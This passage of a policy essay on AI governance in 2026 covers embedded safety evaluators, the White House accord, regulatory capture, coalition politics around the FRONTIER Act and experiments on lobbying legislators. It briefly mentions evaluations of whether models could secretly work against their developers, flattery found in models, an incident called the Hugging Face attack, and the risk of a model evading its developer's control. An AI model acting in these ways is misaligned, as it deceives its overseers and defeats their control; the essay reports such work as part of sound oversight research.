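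Employees of the AI companies had asked the government for help with coordination, but some of the lawmakers most interested in helping wanted the companies to act first. In early September, the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI published a letter urging developers to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

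### From company practice to law

The best evidence for this view comes from the history of safety policies. After Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish something similar. By December 2025 the policies overlapped enough for METR to update a guide to their common elements. From 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish such policies, and companies that had already done so voluntarily could hardly argue that it was impossible.

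Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and published test results. It proposes a federal law that would add regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. Anthropic already produces risk reports and has had METR review several of them.

Companies can also spread a practice without any law. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that in August 2025 each company let the other, a direct competitor, run in-house alignment tests on its public models and publish the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially around misuse, and that both companies' models had some trouble with flattery.

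Lawmakers have so far copied the easier parts of these policies. SB 53 leaves most of a framework's contents to the company, so a developer can obey the law and still remove the promise that safety researchers valued most. Anthropic did this less than two months after the law's duties took effect.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

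According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these "embedded" evaluators would watch models develop during training, track decisions about them, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. This differs from testing a finished model shortly before its release. If it works, some researchers will see the most advanced systems as closely as employees do without joining the company.

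The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Trump did support outside evaluation, and on 29 September he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

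The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't say how the reviews should work. The voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from seven companies in 2023 also called for outside oversight without saying who would do it, as O'Brien and Miller noted at the time. Vague commitments can still lead to concrete measures if someone works out the details. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, as SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported.

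### What the evaluators got

Working out the details took most of the autumn. In September evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. As late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of that account. They reasonably feared leaks of trade secrets, but information that reveals how a model works often also reveals how dangerous it is.

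Anthropic then gave outside evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly challenge those redactions without revealing what they hide.

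OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms, which thezvi collects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower. The table shows the main arrangements at the two companies as of the end of November.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
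| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
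| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

By December, Anthropic had carried out its pledge for one evaluator, though six METR employees can't see everything in a company of several thousand people. OpenAI had started a useful programme, but it fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, but the accord asks for much less than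 Altman had promised.

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers had argued for giving outside evaluators more access. Mikita Balesni watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements and asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already made the commitment, but nobody had a good answer. In October OpenAI fired Balesni and two others, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni and Tomek Korbak said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

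Evaluators also have to consider whether companies will invite them again. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days and three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their report and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine.

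Financial ties create a similar problem. Anthropic named Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The evaluators' letter had said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

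### When caution costs money

Anthropic's safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic therefore removed the promise for close races, where it matters most because a company has a lot to lose by pausing.

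Anthropic's defenders can argue that it had little choice. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach sets out the reasoning behind what the company calls a "race to the top". A developer that cares about safety has to stay at the frontier, because otherwise less careful companies will set the standards there. If so, a pause that lets a careless rival take the lead would make everyone less safe. But a company could use this argument to excuse almost any decision to keep going, since there will usually be a rival that looks less careful.

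Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's chief scientist had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but that evidently didn't commit the company to much. Zuckerberg may be right that a company can sometimes hold back one product by itself. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But these were short delays, and a company that expects Meta to carry on has less reason to accept a long one.

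Anthropic itself was speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research and reported on 5 November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had also finished training another unreleased model in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted everyone to slow down together, so this doesn't make his call insincere, but it does show that a chief executive's public support for slowing down changes little on its own.

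The report is also evidence for working through companies. Anthropic gave METR unreleased scores and interviews with staff while preparing to sell shares to the public, and the result was awkward for the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's many redactions made the work harder to check. Even with the redactions, legislators learned something they could not have found out without the company's help.

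### The charge of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the industry they cover. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

This view assumes that Anthropic is behind the rules. Anthropic did support SB 53, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* notes that Amodei has called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. But Sacks exaggerated the company's role. Campaign groups also lobbied for California's bills, and in 2024 Anthropic pressed for changes meant to make SB 1047 less burdensome.

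Sacks's argument also depends on the rules hurting small competitors more than Anthropic. Regulation often does this, because much of the cost is the same for every company. If a safety programme cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.015% of the $65 billion that Anthropic was on course to earn annually by August 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. The Washington Examiner compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. SB 53 largely avoids the problem, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

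Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't recall them after release. A test before release is therefore a bigger obstacle for these developers than for a company that can fix a model on its own servers. Willison notes that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A rule could still put some of them at a disadvantage without a ban.

Another claim is that the fear is exaggerated. If so, the rules impose costs for no benefit. But if the fear is justified, the rules may be worth having even though they help Anthropic, just as a drug company can profit from a safety rule that also saves lives. Investigating Anthropic's motives won't settle whether the fear is exaggerated. Many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" work for Anthropic's competitors, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear as one company's strategy, although large developers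 could share an interest in keeping out small ones.

Amodei replied in a public statement later that month that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle licensing offices that are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But this doesn't address the concern of regulatory capture's critics, who worry about which companies in an industry thrive.

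A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of sincerity if the rule would also help the company. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. A sincere company might have a 90% chance of backing compulsory risk reports, but a self-interested one that already writes them might have an 80% chance, because its rivals would bear most of the new cost. Anthropic's support should then raise the probability that it is sincere only from 50% to about 53%. If a rule would cost Anthropic more than its rivals, the chances might be 60% and 10%, and its support should raise the probability to about 86%. This is a problem for researchers who work through companies, because the practices that are easiest to turn into law are the ones their own company already follows.

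The record so far is mixed. Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it let METR publish an uncomfortable report. But it dropped its pause pledge, and its objection to the injunction power in the Senate bill seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier call for power to block models. Observers could also check whether a company funds election candidates who oppose the rules it praises, or stops supporting a rule that is about to bind it. A bill that let a government office choose the evaluators and made the largest developers pay for them would be a particularly good test, because Anthropic's own proposal leaves each developer to hire its own.

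## The view that researchers should join broad coalitions

Some researchers want to build coalitions with unions, churches, child-safety groups, consumer organisations and populist conservatives who distrust big technology companies. They need allies because companies are unlikely to push for rules that would cost them more than their rivals, and there are too few alignment researchers to do it alone. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories at its launch, fewer than three per congressional district. SEIU, an American service workers' union with about two million members, would have roughly 4,600 per district if its members were spread evenly across the country.

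These partners have members who vote, and staff who already know the committees. A congressional aide who doesn't know about the risk of loss of control of AI has probably heard from parents about chatbots. The public also seems receptive, though people who want more regulation don't all agree on what kind. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

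### How unlike groups work together

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework, beginning in the late 1980s, to explain policy disputes that last for a decade or more. They sort beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are fundamental values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. People almost never change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject. They include how serious a problem is, what causes it, and whether companies, states or the federal government should deal with it.
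- Secondary beliefs concern details such as thresholds, deadlines and budgets, and people trade these fairly easily.

Groups with very different values can ally if they share policy core beliefs. A priest who thinks some machines offend human dignity and a union organiser who fears for members' jobs may both believe that AI companies shouldn't set their own rules. Alliances on AI are only a few years old, so it's too early to know which will last.

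Some allies have little in common beyond the policy they support. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle described laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. The two groups never had to meet. A politician could vote for the laws to please the bootleggers and justify the vote with the Baptists' arguments.

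AI legislation offers similar opportunities. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, saw support for disclosure and outside audits from both large developers and safety advocates. Anthropic has since shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require both. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would also override some state laws, and only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. A safety group might support this bill for the audits and a company for the single set of rules. The company's interest doesn't make the bill bad, but the safety group should check what the company gets. Campaigners have interests too, and a state lawmaker who opposes overriding state laws, for example, is also defending the powers of state lawmakers.

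Groups can also trade support, each backing something it cares little about in return for help with something it wants. A bill can contain such a trade. A summary from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, describes a proposal with a section that would make large developers manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, but would also override state laws on the subject.

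### Three groups and four demands

Suppose alignment researchers, a union and a conservative family group meet to write a joint letter to Congress. Each group marks four possible demands as wanted, tolerated or rejected.

| Demand | Researchers | Union | Family group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of the most capable models | Wanted | Tolerated | Tolerated |
| No federal override of stricter state laws | Tolerated | Wanted | Wanted |
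| Age limits for companion chatbots | Tolerated | Tolerated | Wanted |
| A federal licence to train very large models | Wanted | Tolerated | Rejected |

A group will sign if the letter contains something it wants and nothing it rejects. All three groups can sign a letter that demands the audits, the protection for state laws and the age limits, because each group wants at least one of these and none rejects any of them. The letter has to leave out the licence, because the family group doesn't trust a federal agency to decide who may build software. This is a serious loss for the researchers, since a licensing office could stop a company from training a dangerous model, while auditors can only report the danger.

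If the groups had kept only the demands that all three wanted, they would have had nothing to ask for.

The researchers might try to save the licence by refusing to back age limits without it. This is a weak threat, because the family group has members in every district and could probably win age limits without the researchers' support. The researchers have more to offer when a partner needs technical help, such as an expert who can tell a committee why a company's objection is wrong.

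Adding a partner can also drive another away. If an AI company joins and rejects the protection for state laws, only the audits and age limits remain. The union merely tolerates these, so it has no reason to sign.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed.

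A short preamble listed several worries, among them lost jobs, lost liberties, national security and human extinction. A signatory needed to share only one.

The prohibition goes further than the licence in the example, yet Bannon and Beck accepted it. It probably helped that the statement named no enforcement agency, technical threshold or penalty, so a conservative who dislikes federal regulators had nothing specific to reject. The House bill of September 2026 to ban superintelligence had to specify all three, and proposed a new federal department, a limit on computing power and prison sentences. Any of these could put off some of the people who signed the statement.

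Signatories also didn't have to work together afterwards. In Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's terms, they shared one policy core belief but weren't an advocacy coalition, because members of a coalition also coordinate their actions. The statement still let researchers show politicians of either party that people on the politicians' own side were worried, although the heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign it.

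### The campaigns against preemption

Broad alliances have had more visible success at blocking proposals. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions and child-safety groups opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, whose voices AI can copy. She briefly agreed to a five-year version with exemptions, then withdrew her support, saying the wording was still unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. The Senate then removed the moratorium almost unanimously. Few of its opponents were thinking about loss of control of AI, but the vote left California freer to pass SB 53 later that year.

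In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan revived preemption with a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* describes a letter opposing the bill, organised that month by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress. The signatories included SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. They argued that the bill would freeze the states' work to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws that had not materialised. Broadband Breakfast reported that another 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected on 16 June.

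MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes two opponents who gave different reasons. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, spoke about keeping working people safe. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, wanted states to be able to respond to new harms while the technology changed quickly.

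It's easier to recruit 130 groups against a bill than for one, because they don't have to agree on a replacement. It's also hard to add demands to a letter with that many signatories. If each group had an independent 2% chance of rejecting a demand, there would be a 67% chance that all 20 groups in a small coalition accepted it, but only a 7% chance that all 130 did. Real groups don't join at random, and the organisers choose whom to ask, but letters with more signatories will usually make fewer demands.

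Demand Progress also overstated its case. Its policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, cited pornographic deepfakes, life-or-death decisions by AI and chatbots that flirt with children, and said the bill would stop the only legal safeguards against these threats. But Hendrix notes that the draft expressly preserved generally applicable state laws and the states' authority over what happens once a model is in use. A state could probably still have punished someone for making a deepfake. The worry had some basis, since the 203 lawmakers predicted that companies would argue in court for a broad reading of the provision. Still, much of what researchers bring to a coalition is their reputation for accuracy, and if they sign such a letter they may have to defend claims they would never have made.

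### Who gained from the July revision

Obernolte and Trahan listened to critics for seven weeks and then introduced the part on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's narrower preemption would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could keep generally applicable laws, rules for the people and businesses that use AI, and laws protecting children.

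This met many of the objections from child-safety and consumer groups. The laws still preempted were the ones alignment researchers cared about most, and the summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. In return, researchers would get federal versions of these laws and an emergency power. The government could suspend a model's development or use if the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, including the risk of the model evading its developer's control.

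Many specialists thought this was a good exchange. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also praised it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office quoted no unions. So the groups most concerned about advanced AI were among the first to welcome a bill that still overrode some state laws, weeks after a much broader alliance had opposed any such override.

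It isn't clear how much the letter from the 130 groups contributed to the revision, because a commission of House Democrats also rejected the June draft, and Trahan needed her party's support more than Demand Progress's. The commission said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

### The September letter to the Senate

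On 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories come closest to the kind of coalition this view recommends. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, alongside the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups. They all endorsed the statement that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

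| Minimum demands | Left to later | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by the government | Protection for whistleblowers | A pause or a ban on superintelligence |
| Compulsory, independent evaluations of models and their development | Further child-safety rules for chatbots | An emergency power to suspend a model |
| A federal minimum that states may exceed | | Jobs and data centres |

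Alignment researchers benefited from this. Child-safety organisations agreed to put binding standards for advanced AI ahead of new rules for children's chatbots, even though the chatbots are much easier to explain to voters. Some large demands were left out, as the licence was in the example. The Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence 11 months earlier but signed a letter without that demand. The signatories also didn't request the emergency power already in the FRONTIER Act, though enforceable standards could include something like it.

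More than 130 organisations, including SEIU, backed the June letter. The September letter made more demands but had the backing of 20 organisations, none of them a union. Its organisers may have had less time to gather support, since they were responding to recent events. A union might also have seen little reason to sign a letter that didn't mention jobs.

### The FRONTIER Act under strain

Obernolte and Trahan's partnership was itself a small coalition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Trahan stressed protection from catastrophic risks. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republicans, liked the bill largely for its single national standard. She said of the June draft that America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

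The sponsors changed the details easily. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June version that required audits every six months for developers earning more than $500 million a year. By July the audits were annual. Only companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years also had to hire an outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would call the sponsors' views on these details secondary beliefs. The sponsors found it much harder to settle whether states may go further than Congress, which is a matter of policy core belief.

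In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. Then Democrats won the House, and Trahan had less reason to accept preemption in exchange for Republican support. Her November outline would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

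The new requirements address a danger that many alignment researchers take very seriously, and Trahan could add them without Obernolte's consent. But a bill without him will attract fewer Republicans, whose votes its supporters would need to override a veto. The stronger text may therefore be less likely to become law, unless the president changes his mind.

Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had still not released the full text by 29 November. In late November, Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If they fail, the bill lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it.

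Trahan also has competition in her own party. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a discussion on 1 December between a Utah Republican, a technology lobbyist and a privacy campaigner. The Republican and the campaigner didn't expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and the lobbyist doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive.

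### Living with partners

A coalition tends to settle on whatever its most reluctant member will accept. Researchers can limit how far this weakens their position by deciding beforehand which demand they would leave the coalition over, and by publishing their own fuller position on the same day as the joint letter. The September signatories called their demands a "minimum threshold", which helps a little, but lawmakers may still treat the minimum as the whole request unless somebody tells them what should come next.

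Coalition partners also have causes of their own. Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Senate bill to ban superintelligence, proposed in June that the federal government take a 50% stake in major AI firms and perhaps use the income for Medicare and education. Federal officials could then block a dangerous project from inside a company, but the government would also have a financial reason to keep that company growing. A researcher who supports the ban but opposes the stake can more easily keep the two separate by signing a letter on one subject than by joining a permanent alliance.

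An unpopular partner can put readers off before they have read the demand. A Democratic staffer may be bothered by Bannon's name, or a Republican one by Demand Progress. A politically mixed list of signatories helps because most readers can find someone on it they trust. Groups can also send separate letters to their own allies. Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they worked with both software companies and civil-liberties groups. An alliance that leans heavily to one side may also help make AI a partisan issue.

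Perhaps the most serious danger is that partners leave once they get what they want. Blackburn nearly did so in 2025, when Ted Cruz offered her exemptions, and her later proposal would override state laws on catastrophic risk. Congressional procedure makes leaving easier. Obernolte and Trahan divided their 269-page draft because as many as eight committees would otherwise have had to consider it. Saxena reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. A group that mainly wanted research funding or teacher training had less reason to keep pushing for the safety rules. Partners can promise one another not to accept exemptions separately, but they can't enforce the promise. Putting the popular and unpopular demands in the same bill helps more, if the committees allow it.

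Researchers can also make themselves hard to replace by catching details that a church or a union could easily miss. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

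### Present harms and catastrophe

Other AI researchers are among the hardest partners to win over. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause on training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that it dwelt on imagined future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, including worker exploitation, data taken without consent and synthetic media that reproduces prejudice. They and other critics worry that, because attention and money are scarce, a hearing about extinction will replace one about discrimination. Talk of future dangers can also benefit AI companies by making their products sound powerful and delaying rules that would apply today.

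Researchers who fear catastrophe answer that society can't wait for one before preparing. They also see a common cause behind present and future harms, since developers who can't reliably stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm may not be able to control a much more capable system either. That is plausible, but some present harms have little to do with control, since a hiring system can discriminate while doing exactly what its operator wants.

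Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, then asked how much various dangers worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

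This is good evidence that an alarming headline doesn't push other worries out of a reader's mind, at least straight away. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a survey participant can rate every danger as very serious, while a committee has limited days for hearings and a foundation that spends a grant on one subject can't spend it on another. Signatories to the September letter to the Senate could be equally worried about children and about loss of control, but they still had to choose their minimum demands, and they left the new rules for children's chatbots until later.

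Gebru and her colleagues asked for transparency and accountability in 2023, and researchers worried about catastrophe ask for much the same. The two groups could probably support the same audit law, but they would have to agree on what the auditors should examine. Auditors looking for discrimination need to know how employers and landlords use a model, while auditors concerned about loss of control need access to unreleased models and to the company's training records. If the law mentions only "independent audits", the regulator will choose between these later, and one side may not get the audit it wanted.

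## Whether briefings and messages change what lawmakers do

All five views assume that lawmakers respond to what outsiders tell them. The records of ControlAI and CAIP can't be used to test this, because they have no comparison group. Some political scientists have created one by choosing at random which legislators receive a message. If enough legislators take part, a large difference in behaviour between those who got the message and those who didn't is unlikely to be due to chance.

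Campaigns often run together four outcomes that these experiments keep apart:

- Attention means that a legislator or aide opens an email, clicks on a link or turns up to a briefing.
- Stated support means that a legislator endorses a position in public, as ControlAI's 100 or so supporters did.
- A formal act uses the powers of the office. A legislator might co-sponsor a bill (add their name to it as a supporter), amend it or vote on it.
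- Enacted policy means that the bill becomes law or the money goes into the budget.

A campaign can complete many of the steps on this list and still fail. According to a report from Virginia Commonwealth University, state legislators proposed nearly 900 AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed.

### Emails about AI

The largest experiment on AI measured lawmakers' attention. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the United States (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

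The Schiffs wrote six emails and assigned them to legislators at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar in December. An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar.

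Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. In a later article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the gain from stories at 30%. The ethical and economic versions did equally well with legislators of both parties.

These are relative gains, so their practical size depends on how many offices engaged with the control emails. If 5% did, stories brought in 17 extra responses per thousand emails and expert information brought in 14. If only 1% did, each brought in about three.

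The same arithmetic gives stories only a small lead over expert information. If the Schiffs sent each type of email to a third of the offices, about 2,400 offices received each type. With a control rate of 5%, the gain from stories would be 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 3.0. Stories would lead expert information by 0.3 points, which is well within sampling error. A small difference between ethical and economic emails could have gone unnoticed for the same reason.

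Part of the gain may also come from the links themselves, because a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click on than a think tank's home page. A legislator can read that story without becoming any more interested in AI policy.

Still, the result is useful to researchers deciding whether to present every concern as competition with China, because ethics got as much attention, at least in 2021. But neither version was about loss of control, so the experiment doesn't show how legislators would react to an email about human extinction. Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy. Legislators have seen many more AI bills since then, so a similar email would probably stand out less today.

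Experiments on other subjects suggest that getting legislators to open an email may not get them to engage further. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports that, in emails about childhood trauma, including figures on what the trauma cost the legislator's own state raised the opening rate of the first email by 42.6%, compared with including other data about the state. The cost figures had no effect on how many legislators clicked on the policy brief or asked to consult the researchers.

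It also matters whose story the sender tells. According to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, legislators clicked more often on a fact sheet about substance use when senders described their own experience of it or their reasons for studying it. When senders told somebody else's story, legislators opened the emails and clicked less often. This seems to conflict with the Schiffs' success with Robert Williams's story, though the Schiffs compared it with a dull email about a think tank. An alignment researcher could easily tell a personal story by explaining what made them start to worry.

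### Briefings from inside the legislature

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings affect which bills legislators co-sponsor (*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, 2018). A staffer for the Veterans Caucus in a southern state legislature briefed legislators one at a time on bills already under consideration. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer said that the experiment covered 16 bills and about 75 legislators, and that the staffer briefed each legislator on roughly four of the bills, drawn at random. This let him compare how often legislators co-sponsored the bills they had been briefed on with how often they co-sponsored the rest.

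The briefings raised co-sponsorship by 60%, or about five percentage points. Each meeting covered four bills, so this is roughly one extra co-sponsorship for every five meetings. About 300 legislator-bill pairs received a briefing and 900 didn't, which gives the effect a rough 95% range of one to nine points. One briefing criticised its bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to co-sponsor the bill or vote for it. They were evidently responding to the content and not just doing the visitor a favour.

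The briefings increased support among legislators who were already inclined to back a bill but did not win over the others, which widened the gap between the two groups. This is modestly encouraging for campaigners who mostly meet sympathetic legislators, because a briefing may turn vague sympathy into a signature, but it suggests that a clear explanation will not convert opponents.

Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he held the meetings himself. He was an outside academic working for a caucus, a role close to that of TechCongress and Horizon fellows. He also knew what the experiment was testing, so he may have been unusually persuasive if he hoped for a particular result.

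### Four experiments with lobbyists

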